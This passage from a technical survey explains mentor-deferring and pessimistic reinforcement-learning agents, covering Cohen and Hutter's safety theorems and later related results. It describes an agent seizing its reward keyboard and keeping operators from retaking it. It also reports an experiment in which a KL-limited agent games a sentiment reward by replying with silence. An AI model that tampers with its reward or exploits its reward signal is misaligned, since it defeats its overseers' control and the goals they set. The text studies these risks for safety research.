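In the dosing example, suppose the agent is sure that the doctor who mentors it always gives the standard dose. At β = 0.95, the pessimistic value is 0.4. With probability 0.6, the sampled value is 0.7, which is 0.3 higher than the pessimistic value, and the random amount is less than 0.3 in 15 percent of cases. Including the case of model B, the agent has a 12 percent chance of deferring. The chance is 3 percent at β = 0.8 and zero at β = 0.5, where the agent expects more from its own plan than any model predicts for the doctor's.

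The random amount must be able to fall arbitrarily close to zero, so that the agent sometimes asks the mentor even when the mentor's advantage is small. It must also sometimes exceed 1, so that, unless the pessimistic value is zero, the agent sometimes acts for itself regardless of what it samples.

The performance proofs rest on three assumptions:

- The true world is one of the agent's world models.
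- The mentor's true policy is one of its mentor models.
- The rewards the agent receives never fall below some fixed positive number, although its models may predict a reward of zero.

The first assumption is weak if the set contains every world whose probabilities a program can compute, but an agent with so many models is impossible to run. With a smaller set, the assumption can easily be false. The designers control whether the third assumption holds, since they decide what rewards to send. It ensures that the pessimistic value is zero only finitely often. In an online post about Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen notes that violating this assumption would invalidate only the performance results, not the safety results.

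### Why the top models come to agree

A model can keep its weight only if its predictions converge to the true ones. For example, if a drug helps half of all patients and a model puts the rate at 60 percent, data from 1,000 patients typically reduce that model's weight relative to the truth to about a billionth of its initial value. This convergence was already known for single models, but the top set can change at every step, and in an infinite set the weight might keep moving to new models that haven't failed yet.

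Cohen and Hutter prove that this has probability zero. Each model's weight converges to a limit, and the limits sum to 1, so weight cannot keep shifting to models further down the infinite list. Eventually, every model in the top set therefore comes from a finite group of surviving models. All the surviving models' predictions converge to the truth, so the worst prediction in the top set does too. The largest difference between the predicted and true probabilities, over all future events, goes to zero.

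The agreement extends only to the future that the agent's actual behavior leads to. Suppose one model predicts that pressing a certain button does nothing and another predicts that it destroys the hospital. If nobody ever presses the button, both models can keep their weight forever. The safety proof uses this limitation, but the performance proof has to overcome it, because the agent must not undervalue the mentor's way of acting just because it has seen too little of it.

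### Catching up with the mentor

The main performance result is that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's pessimistic policy eventually comes arbitrarily close to the value of the mentor's policy or exceeds it. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose the mentor's policy is better than the agent's by some fixed margin at infinitely many times.
2. With probability 1, the weights of the true world and the true mentor policy stay above some positive level. At each of those times the agent therefore has at least a fixed chance of sampling both, drawing a small random amount and deferring.
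3. It also has at least a fixed chance of deferring for k steps in a row. The top models must therefore become accurate about what happens when the mentor acts for k steps, or they would lose their weight.
4. The agent always follows the policy with the highest pessimistic value. By these accurate predictions, its policy is at least about as good as letting the mentor act for k steps and then taking over. The mentor's advantage must therefore come from later steps.
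5. The same holds for every k. But discounting limits the value of everything after k steps to γᵏ, which at γ = 0.9 and k = 50 is about 0.005. For large enough k this is less than the supposed margin, which is a contradiction.

The proof shows that the agent's value eventually matches the value that any surviving pair of models predicts for the mentor, not only the true mentor's value. When the agent samples such a pair, the sampled value therefore exceeds the pessimistic value by less and less, and the random amount is rarely small enough to trigger a request. This proves the second performance result, that the probability of deferring goes to zero.

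This theorem compares both policies from the agent's current position. If the agent destroys an expensive machine in its first week, it is compared with a mentor who starts with the machine already destroyed, so the agent can satisfy the theorem without ever making up the loss. Asymptotic optimality does not count past mistakes either. Any protection against irreversible damage has to come from the safety theorem.

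Neither performance result includes a time bound. According to Cohen and Hutter, nobody had found finite performance bounds for agents in such general environments, except bounds on the agents' errors in predicting the results of their own behavior. Later agents with mentors have finite performance bounds under narrower assumptions. The probability that the agent defers to the mentor goes to zero, but this doesn't imply a finite number of requests. If the chance of deferring at step t were 1/t, the agent would be expected to ask about 14 times in its first million steps, and the expected total would grow without limit. In his summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah wrote that the agent queries the mentor finitely many times, which is more than the theorem proves.

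### An agent that respects precedent

By the safety theorem, if β is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent will never be the first to make an event E happen. An event is any set of histories that end in an action, such as all histories in which the agent has just prescribed two drugs that no patient has ever taken together.

The proof uses an imaginary world, μ_E. It is identical to the true world μ until E happens, and from then on every reward is zero. (The earlier proof that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep jumping off cliffs used the opposite world, in which one more jump brings the maximum reward forever.)

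1. Let c_E be the prior weight of μ_E divided by the prior weight of μ. Until E happens, the two worlds give the same probability to everything the agent sees, so the ratio of their weights stays at c_E.
2. The models outside the top set have a combined weight of less than 1 − β. If μ_E has a weight above 1 − β, it must therefore be in the top set.
3. In μ_E, an action that causes E leads to no reward at all. Any policy that takes such an action now has a pessimistic value of zero.
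4. If some other policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent follows a policy that doesn't cause E now. If no policy does, the agent defers to the mentor.

The agent may still plan to cause E next week, since the rewards before then count. But it replans at every step, and next week it will decide against causing E by the same calculation.

This argument can fail only if μ_E drops out of the top set, which requires the weight of the true world to fall very low. Unlikely events can lower that weight, but a large fall is improbable. The reciprocal of the weight behaves like the price of a share that on average neither rises nor falls. If the share had more than a 1 percent chance of ever rising a hundredfold, someone could make an average profit by buying it and selling only after such a rise. No such profit is possible when the price stays constant on average, so the true world's weight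 has at most a 1 percent chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its starting value.

Combining the two parts gives the bound. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true world. The guarantee covers the agent's whole life, however long it is.

Cohen and Hutter call this the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. A corollary is that, with the same probability, causing E is never useful to the agent as a means to something else, because the agent's pessimistic value would be zero from then on.

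### How close to 1 β has to be

The product c_E w(μ) is the prior weight of μ_E. If it is one in a million, a 1 percent chance of failure requires

1 − β = 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸,

so β has to be 0.99999999. At β = 0.95 the formula gives a failure chance of "at most 50,000", which is no guarantee at all.

More complicated events need an even higher β. In many theories of this kind, a model's prior weight halves with each extra bit in the program that describes it. If the program for μ_E is 20 bits longer than the program for μ, c_E is about 10⁻⁶. If it is 100 bits longer, c_E is about 10⁻³⁰, and 1 − β must be below about 10⁻³² for the same guarantee. Three letters of ordinary computer text take 24 bits, so describing a realistic catastrophe could easily take more than 100.

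Cohen and Hutter point out that a period of training in which the mentor makes all the decisions can largely remove the factor w(μ). The posterior at the end can serve as the new prior, and it may give the true world a large weight. Suppose w(μ) and c_E are both 0.001 at the start, and training raises w(μ) to 0.5. The required 1 − β then rises from 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁶. But training can't raise c_E while E has not happened, because the two worlds predict the same data, so the required β still depends on how plausible the prior made the catastrophe, however much the agent learns.

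A single β protects against many events at once. The guarantee fails only if the true world's weight falls too low, which would remove the protection for every event, so designers don't have to add up the risks for separate events. If the risk is 1 percent for an event with c_E = 10⁻⁶, there is a 99 percent chance that the agent respects precedent for all events with a c_E at least that large.

Designers also don't have to define the events. The set of world models has to contain μ_E, so Cohen and Hutter let it contain every world that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory. If a program can also recognize E within slightly stricter limits, it can simulate the true world, check for E at every step and set the rewards to zero once E happens, so μ_E is in the set. To cover the event that Cohen's post describes as "everyone is probably about to be dead", designers only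 need to know roughly how much computation it would take to recognize it.

### What the theorem does not prevent

The theorem covers only the first occurrence of an event, and only if the mentor doesn't cause it. If the doctor once prescribes the two drugs together and the agent then receives a positive reward, the agent rules out μ_E and may prescribe the combination itself. Giving the same drugs to a patient with kidney disease would still be a new event, but it is more complicated, so the theorem needs a higher β to cover it.

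The theorem also does not rule out an agent that makes disaster unavoidable and then defers to the mentor. Suppose E is driving off a cliff. An agent could drive toward the edge until no action can stop the car, find that its pessimistic value is zero and hand the wheel to the mentor. The mentor would then take the last action before the fall, so the agent would still respect precedent in the theorem's sense. Pessimism gives the agent a reason to avoid the cliff earlier, since it expects no reward after the fall, but this reason may be weak under heavy discounting.

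The theorem can cover such cases if the event is defined differently. "Taking an action that will probably lead to a fall" is also an event, and it happens as soon as the agent takes the action. In the post on Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen adds that this event may not belong to the same complexity class as the fall itself. A fall is easy to recognize, but recognizing an action that will lead to one may require simulating everything in between. The set of world models may therefore have to be larger, and β higher, for slow disasters.

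A second corollary shows that the probability of the agent ever taking an action the mentor would never take goes to zero as β approaches 1, provided a program can determine within the limits which actions those are. "Never" here means with a probability of exactly zero. If the mentor is a tired doctor with a one-in-a-billion chance of prescribing a fatal dose at some moment, the corollary does not cover that dose.

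### A mentor who flips coins

However close β is to 1, an agent may not behave just like its mentor. Cohen and Hutter found a counterexample in which the agent has two actions, heads and tails. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 1/2, and the mentor chooses between them by flipping a fair coin.

The mentor's policy has a value of 3/4, so by the performance theorem the agent's value must eventually stay at or above 3/4, apart from an error that goes to zero. But the agent's policy is deterministic, and strictly alternating between heads and tails does not meet this bound. At γ = 0.9, alternating has a value of only about 0.737 from any step where the agent picks tails, because the better reward comes one step later. To make up for this, the agent has to pick heads more than half the time in the long run. The proof guarantees at least about 51 percent heads at γ = 0.9, though the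 actual share could be much higher, since always choosing heads is the best policy.

A statistical test can detect even a small bias if it runs for long enough. Suppose an observer starts with equal odds on a fair coin and a slightly biased one, and E is the event that the observer becomes 99 percent sure of the bias. If the mentor made every choice, the chance of E ever happening would be at most about 1 percent, by the same betting argument as before. Cohen and Hutter prove that with the pessimistic agent, E happens with probability 1 at every β.

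This doesn't contradict the safety theorem, even though E is new and easy to recognize, because the theorem allows the mentor to cause E. When β is very close to 1, the agent almost certainly doesn't cause E, so the coin flip that finally convinces the observer must be the mentor's. An event that the mentor alone would cause only once in a hundred lives can thus become certain when the agent and mentor share control. The theorem protects against an event only if the mentor is certain not to cause it, or at least very unlikely to cause it in the situations that the agent brings about. Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023), describes the result as one about novel events that "a mentor would never cause".

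In this example, the agent does better by departing from what the mentor would do. Cohen and Hutter need such improvements to justify the design, because without them a program that simply imitated the mentor might do equally well. They argue informally that people often fail to notice patterns that are 99 percent certain given what they have seen, and that an agent with β = 0.99 could use these patterns to do better. This is plausible at β = 0.99, but at the β of 0.99999999 in the calculation above, the agent could rely only on patterns with at most a one-in-100-million chance of being coincidence, and people probably miss far fewer of those.

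### Tampering with the reward

A different argument suggests that a moderate β might already prevent one important failure. Suppose the agent runs on a computer in Oxford, where operators watch what it does and type in its rewards. The data fit both a model in which reward depends on the operators' satisfaction and a model in which it depends on which keys are pressed on a certain keyboard. An advanced agent that believed the keyboard model could gain by seizing the keyboard and making sure nobody ever took it back.

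Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, explain why learning may not correct this belief. An agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what pleased its operators, and no observation can refute that conclusion. An ordinary Bayesian agent that is unsure which model is right would also have a reason to experiment with tampering to find out.

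Suppose the keyboard model has a weight of 0.9 and the satisfaction model 0.1. Seizing the keyboard is worth 1 in the keyboard model and 0.05 in the satisfaction model, because it would horrify the operators. Useful work is worth 0.8 in both. An agent that averages over the models values seizing the keyboard at 0.905, so it seizes it. At β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers both models and values the seizure at 0.05, so it does useful work. At β = 0.8, it considers only the keyboard model and seizes the keyboard.

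The argument therefore requires β to be high enough to include the satisfaction model, which may be a much weaker condition than the safety theorem's. In a post on his and Hutter's agent, Cohen expects this to take a far lower β than a strong guarantee against killing everyone would. But nobody has proved that the satisfaction model would keep enough weight. If the agent's prior favors simple models, it may give much more weight to "these keys produce reward" than to a model of human satisfaction.

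What the operators reward also matters. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen imagines a box that displays a number for how good the world is. An agent that correctly believed its reward came from the box might still seek power to keep the number high. If reward instead depends on a person's satisfaction, that person may object to the agent taking over.

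Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the arguments for worry and for reassurance are both informal. As a precaution, they take the worry more seriously and ask for more rigor from arguments that an agent would be safe. The safety theorem makes the reassurance more rigorous. Seizing the keyboard for the first time is an unprecedented event, so a high enough β prevents it even if the agent gives the satisfaction model no weight.

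### An agent nobody can run

Cohen and Hutter describe an algorithm for the agent that is accurate to within a chosen error. At γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, it looks 459 steps ahead and considers every possible future. With only two actions, two possible rewards and nothing else to observe, there are about 10²⁷⁶ of these futures. The algorithm also picks the worst model separately at every step, so the worst case can come from different models at different times. Its plans can therefore be more cautious than those of the agent as defined, which evaluates the whole future with one model.

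Any usable version would have to be an approximation, and Cohen concedes in a post on Cohen and Hutter's agent that approximations might lose the safety results. The proof requires μ_E to be among the models, and nothing ensures that a handful of trained neural networks would include a model of a world that behaves normally until one particular disaster. One idea in the post is to train an adversary to look for a simple world model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad. RAMBO, the offline method that trains its world model against the policy, is similar, but it doesn't search for the simplest such model.

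Bernardi, Reber and colleagues, a team that Cohen advised, estimated a distribution over each action's value instead of using world models. Their project appears in *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*. Their agent judges an action by a low quantile of this distribution, which the action's value will probably exceed. They tested it on a small grid with random rewards and movements, surrounded by cliffs where a single step ended all future reward. The agent stopped asking its mentor for help, earned more than the mentor and never fell.

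That result shows that an agent can ask its mentor less and outperform it while staying safe, in at least one world with traps. But the test was easy. The mentor chose at random among safe actions, so it was not hard to beat. All the cliffs also worked the same way, whereas the theorem is meant to prevent failures unlike anything the agent has met.

Larger problems need good estimates of uncertainty that can be computed quickly. Cohen's thesis contributes a faster version of Gaussian processes, whose computing time grows only slightly faster than the number of data points, rather than with the cube of that number as it normally does. The thesis reports significantly better predictions than other fast methods on standard tests. Using such models in a pessimistic agent proved harder. Cohen told Hear This Idea that putting the theory into practice was "tricky" and that something in the current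 attempt wasn't working.

### Good events that have no precedent

The safety theorem applies to good and bad events alike. The first cure for a disease is unprecedented, and a world in which all reward stops after the cure fits the data as well as one in which all reward stops after a massacre. At a given β, the agent therefore avoids new events with a simple enough description, including good ones.

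One reply is that the mentor can try new actions first. Once the doctor has tried a new treatment and the reward has continued, the agent may use it too, perhaps better than the doctor does. The coin-flip agent improves on its mentor using only actions the mentor also takes. But progress then depends on the mentor's willingness and ability to try new things, and a major reason to want an advanced agent is that it might find what people can't.

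Shah nevertheless finds the basic idea underrated, because an agent that never does anything drastic in a new situation would avoid the worst outcomes. Uncertainty alone doesn't make an agent this cautious. Shah gives the example of a robot that meets lava for the first time and doesn't know whether stepping on it is good or bad. If the two possibilities cancel out, the expected reward of stepping on it is zero, so a robot that maximizes expected reward has no reason to go around, while one that plans for bad outcomes does.

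Shah doubts whether any method that uses no knowledge of human values can be both safe enough to rule out all catastrophes and useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. Critics have raised the same doubt about impact measures, which penalize an agent for changing the world too much.

### How long a safe agent would defer

In the post on Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen expects a more pessimistic agent to need more observations before it starts to act, and is unsure how useful it would be at a β that people could trust. Shah goes further, saying that an agent with a safe β may always defer. Under its assumptions, the second performance theorem rules out literally always deferring, since the probability of deferring goes to zero at any β below 1. But the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes, and a simple case shows how long it can be.

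Suppose the agent gives the true world prior weight 1/2. The other half is split among worlds that match the true one until step n and give no reward from then on, with weight 1/(2n(n + 1)) for each n. Every step that brings a reward rules out one of these worlds. Just before step n, the true world has weight n/(n + 1). While this is at most β, the top set must also contain the next most likely model, the world where rewards stop at step n. Every policy is worth zero in that world, so the agent defers.

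| β | Steps on which the agent defers |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | the first 19 |
| 0.99 | the first 99 |
| 0.99999999 | the first 99,999,999 |

The agent in this example knows everything about its world except whether the rewards will stop. At the β that the earlier calculation required, it would still leave every decision to its mentor for more than three years at one decision per second, or about 1.9 million years at one decision per week.

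A different prior can shorten the wait. If the worlds where rewards stop together had a millionth of the true world's weight, the agent would start to act after about 100 steps at the same β. But if the designers made every imagined catastrophe a million times less likely, c_E would also shrink by a factor of a million. 1 − β would then have to be a million times smaller to give the same safety guarantee, and the wait would be as long as before. To shorten it without losing protection, the designers would have to lower the weight of the baseless fears but not the real dangers, which requires some of the knowledge about catastrophes that the theorem was meant to make unnecessary.

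## Later proofs for agents that consult a mentor

The theory of the β-pessimistic agent gives no upper bound on how long the agent defers to its mentor or how long it takes to catch up with the mentor. Several other agents that ask for help do have such bounds, because their designers assumed more about the world or gave the agent an easier task.

### A short list of possible worlds

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved a regret bound of this kind a year before Cohen and Hutter published their agent. The world is a finite-state MDP that may contain traps. The agent starts with N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis specifies both the transition probabilities and the mentor's policy.

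In every hypothesis, the mentor must never take an action that lowers the best value achievable in the long run, and in every state must have a chance of more than ε of taking an optimal action. At ε = 0.1, a mentor who avoids all such traps but takes an optimal action only one time in nine would qualify.

The agent works as follows.

1. At the start of each interval of T steps, it draws a hypothesis from its posterior and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis.
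2. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the mentor some chance of taking that action. If so, it takes the action. Otherwise it delegates the step to the mentor.
3. It updates the posterior after every step and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below η.

The true mentor takes only safe actions, so any action that passes the check in step 2 is safe as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list.

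In Kosoy's version of the two-button problem, the good button gives a reward of 1 at every press, and one press of the bad button ends all reward. For each button, the agent has a hypothesis under which the mentor would never press it, so the agent delegates its first step. The mentor's press rules out one hypothesis, after which the agent needs no more help. Learning takes longer with a less reliable mentor, but each delegation is still informative. If the drawn hypothesis is true, the mentor will eventually take the action in question, which refutes the hypotheses that exclude it, but if the mentor keeps choosing something else, the drawn hypothesis loses weight.

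With suitable η and T, the regret as a share of the highest possible value is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, an agent with an effective horizon of 100 million steps loses 1 percent of the value and delegates 100 times. Regret is measured against the best policy from the first step, so it would include the whole loss from falling into a trap. The agent can also end up performing far better than its mentor.

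The main restriction is the list of hypotheses, because both bounds contain a factor of N^(3/2), which is about 32 for ten hypotheses and a billion for a million. The designers must also fix γ in advance, because η and T depend on it.

### An imitator that acts only where its models agree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) allows any kind of world and infinitely many hypotheses, but the agent only tries to act as its mentor would. It therefore needs models of the mentor's policy but not of the world.

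The agent keeps a model of the mentor in its top set if the model's posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the more probable ones. For example, if three models of a doctor have weights of 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, and α is 0.1, the top set contains only the first two. The agent's probability of taking an action is the lowest probability that any top model gives that action. These probabilities add up to less than 1 when the top models disagree, and the agent asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

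| | Model A (0.6) | Model B (0.39) | Model C (0.01) | Agent, α = 0.05 | Agent, α = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 70% | 60% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| High dose | 30% | 40% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Ask the doctor | | | | 10% | 40% |

Model C is too improbable to be in the top set at α = 0.05. Lowering α to 0.005 adds it to the set, and the agent then leaves every high dose to the doctor.

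If the top set contains the true model, the probability that the agent chooses a given action on its own is at most the probability that the mentor would choose it, so the agent never takes an action that the mentor would never take. The probability that the true model ever leaves the top set is at most α/w, where w is the true model's prior weight.

The agent also asks less and less often. If θ is its probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

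|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of actions. The agent may still ask infinitely often. A probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy a bound of this kind and lead to about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

Cohen and colleagues tested the agent on an invented travel agency, where an employee picks restaurants for three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and each client wants a particular random mix. A client quits when the evidence for some other mix reaches 100 to 1. The agent had about half a million models of the employee and used α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked about 487 times per run, or roughly 4 percent of the client requests, and no client quit. The bound above is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for these settings, which is far too loose to predict how often the agent will ask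 in practice.

Another theorem limits the probability that an event unlikely under the mentor will happen over any fixed period when the agent shares control, provided the world responds in the same way to an action whoever chose it. The β-pessimistic agent has no such guarantee, as the example of the coin-flipping mentor showed. But the limit shrinks extremely slowly as the event becomes less likely under the mentor. With the travel agency's settings, it falls below 1 percent only for events that the employee alone would cause with a probability below about e^(−3×10²⁰), so in practice the theorem protects only against what the mentor would never do.

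Both kinds of guarantee require the true mentor to be among the models, but Cohen and colleagues concede that no computational model will match a real person exactly. The designers must also estimate w to choose α.

### How an optimizer exploits an honest imitator

An imitator can't do better than the people it copies. Developers of language models get around this by training the imitator further with reinforcement learning, using a KL penalty to keep the new policy close to the old one. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty gives weak protection if the old policy is a Bayesian imitator.

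The problem arises in situations the imitator has never seen. Suppose a group of doctors would never give drug X. A Bayesian imitator that faces a new kind of patient can't be sure of that, so it might assign X a probability of 1 in 1,000. A policy that always gives X to such a patient has an infinite KL divergence from the doctors, but its divergence from the imitator is only ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

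The theorem concerns a policy that gets nearly the highest achievable reward, possibly by tampering. Let E be an event that has never happened before, and let Δ be the number of bits needed to describe E, the reward function and a target value, plus a constant. Once E happens, some policy reaches the target value while its KL divergence from the imitator is at most about Δ bits.

1. For every model of the humans in the imitator's mixture, construct a twin that behaves identically until E happens and pursues maximum reward afterward.
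2. The twin's program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. The two models make the same predictions until E happens, so no amount of earlier data changes this ratio.
4. After E, a share of at least about 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's weight predicts reward-maximizing behavior. A policy that behaves this way uses up at most Δ bits of KL, no matter how long it continues.

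Cohen and Hutter's safety proof uses a twin of the true world in the same way, but there the twin makes the agent cautious, while here it makes extreme behavior possible even under a tight limit. If Δ is 50 bits (about 34.7 nats), a limit of 35 nats over the agent's whole life would not prevent such behavior.

More training data barely helps. As the data grows, more of the simple events will already have occurred in it, so E has to be more complex. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Limiting total variation instead of KL would make matters worse, because the only actions to become more likely would be those that maximize reward, even if the old policy is the trusted humans' own.

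### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. Another model scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent received that score as its reward. Mixtral was also the policy the agent had to stay close to. Instead of the usual penalty, the agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

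With a budget of 20 nats, the agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply gets a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies. With 10 nats, it could do only part of this.

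GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated untrained Mixtral the better teacher in 84.7 percent of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 88.7 percent with the 20-nat agent. A 10-nat budget lets a policy always do what Mixtral would do once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations.

In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were at least as frequent, although the average divergence per token was lower. A developer who watches only this average could therefore miss the change.

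The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can, with only a small KL divergence, push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would not follow. It doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing behavior is simple to describe, because silence would be a simple pattern under any reward. The damage was mild, and Mixtral is only a rough stand-in for a Bayesian imitator.

### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

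The proposed remedy is to measure KL from the 2021 pessimistic imitator. If the true model is in the top set, that imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the trusted humans do. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the humans, so a limit on its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the humans. In the example with drug X, if even one top model rules the drug out, the imitator assigns it zero probability, and a policy that might give the drug would exceed any budget.

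Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Sometimes the imitator allows no action, and the agent then has to ask for help or stop.

Even with a perfect model of the humans, an event that they cause once in a million times could reach a probability of about 76 percent within a budget of 10 nats. The rule gives firm protection only against things the humans would never do. A budget tight enough to cover rare mistakes would also leave the agent less room to improve on the humans.

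Nobody has tested the remedy, because nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator. An ensemble could stand in for the top set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis. The members of reward ensembles often share the same errors, which is another reason for this caution.

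### Asking in unfamiliar states

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not use Bayesian models. They assume that what is safe in one state is probably safe in a similar one. For instance, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably need the same treatment. More precisely, they assume that if the agent copies in one state what the mentor did in another, its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step differs from the mentor's by at most a constant times the distance between the states.

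This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent that asks the mentor for help at a rate that falls toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some world, even if the mentor never would. Suppose states are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own correct action. A wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps knows the right action in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the others and makes about 450,000 mistakes, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

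They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent runs such a learner to predict the mentor's action. It takes the predicted action if the mentor chose that action when the agent asked for help in a state within distance r of the current one. Otherwise it asks for help.

The learner limits the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the danger of each one. The agent must also ask the mentor at random from time to time, or the learner would get no feedback in familiar states. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) balances these needs over T steps, for states with n dimensions.

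- The agent asks T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) times.
- The learner makes T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes.
- With r = T^(−2/(2n+2)), each mistake adds a danger of order r.
- The total added danger is the product of the last two, T^(−1/(2n+2)), which goes to zero as T grows.

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent can also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets. Plaut and colleagues answered this by applying the same algorithm to a different danger, that the agent's next state differs from the one the mentor's action would have led to. If the total chance of such a departure is δ, the agent loses at most about δT in reward from ending up in worse states. The regret is therefore also of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the agent achieves this without needing to see any rewards. This regret compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and follows their own path, so it includes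 all the reward lost to the agent's past mistakes.

Kosoy's bound and one by Maillard and colleagues from the same year hold only for finitely many states, so an agent can eventually ask about every state. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, but their agent has no guarantee of doing better than its mentor, while Kosoy's does.

Their result is also weak when states have many dimensions. In a million steps, ignoring constant factors, the agent asks about 32,000 times with one dimension, 534,000 times with ten and 934,000 with 100. It needs a confirmed example near almost every state it might meet, and the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It must also measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest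 that an initial set of offline data could reduce the number of questions.

### An agent with more to lose than to gain

Ebtekar and Cohen returned to fully general worlds in April 2026 with an agent they call Golden Handcuffs. Like the β-pessimistic agent, it has a single life and considers every world a program could generate. But it maximizes average value over its posterior instead of worst-case value, and its caution comes from one change to the prior. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that rewards as low as −L are possible, where L is a large number. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it sees at most a small gain in trying anything new, and possibly a very large loss.

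Before each action, the agent computes the highest expected value it can achieve, scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1. If that value is −1 or less, a mentor acts instead. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to a reward of −L forever, starting now, and probability 1 − p to a reward of 1 forever. The value is then 1 − (L + 1)p, so the mentor takes over when p is at least 2/(L + 1). For L = 2²⁰, or about a million, this threshold is about 2 in a million.

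This rule provides safety, but the agent doesn't learn from it what its mentors can do, so it also follows them on a schedule. At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), it picks one of its mentors at random and lets that mentor act for a rollout of ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. At γ = 0.99 and t = 1 million, a rollout lasts 230 steps and the agent acts on its own for about 100 steps between rollouts, so mentors are in control about 70 percent of the time. That share falls to about 26 percent at a billion steps and 4 percent at a trillion.

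Ebtekar and Cohen prove a bound on how quickly the agent catches up with its best mentor. For any fixed margin, the number of steps among the first T at which the agent's value is worse than the best mentor's by more than that margin grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), for any ε > 0. Cohen and Hutter had proved only that their agent eventually catches up with a single mentor. As in Cohen and Hutter's theorem, the comparison with the mentor does not count the agent's past mistakes.

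### Stopping complexity and the safety proof

To prove that the agent is safe, Ebtekar and Cohen need a measure of how novel a moment is. They use stopping complexity, which other researchers introduced in 2017 and 2018. The stopping complexity of a moment is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the agent's history from the beginning and halts at exactly that moment.

"Halt the first time a patient gets both drugs" is a short program, so that moment is novel. A program that halts at the 5,381,204th routine dose would normally have to contain that number, which takes more than 22 bits. Round numbers are an exception, so a mentor might have to take over at step one million only because "one million" is short to describe.

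The stopping probability M is the chance that a program made of random bits halts at exactly this moment. If the stopping complexity is k, M is at least 2^(−k).

1. The agent's prior is equivalent to running a random program to generate the world. Some of these programs have two parts: one generates an ordinary world, and the other reads the history and switches every later reward to −L when it halts.
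2. Until the second part halts, such a program predicts the same things as the ordinary world it contains, so experience can't count against it.
3. The posterior probability that endless punishment begins now is therefore at least M times a constant, which reflects the length of the code that joins the two parts.
4. If M is at least c/(L + 1), for a suitable constant c, the agent's value is −1 or less, and a mentor takes over.
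5. The same calculation applies to the moment just after an action. An action that would create such a novel moment has a value of −1 or less. When the agent acts for itself its best action is worth more than −1, so it never picks one of these.

Let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that can recognize an event E. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is another constant, the agent never causes E before one of its mentors does. This holds with certainty. By contrast, Cohen and Hutter's guarantee holds with high probability and requires more pessimism when the true world has a low prior weight.

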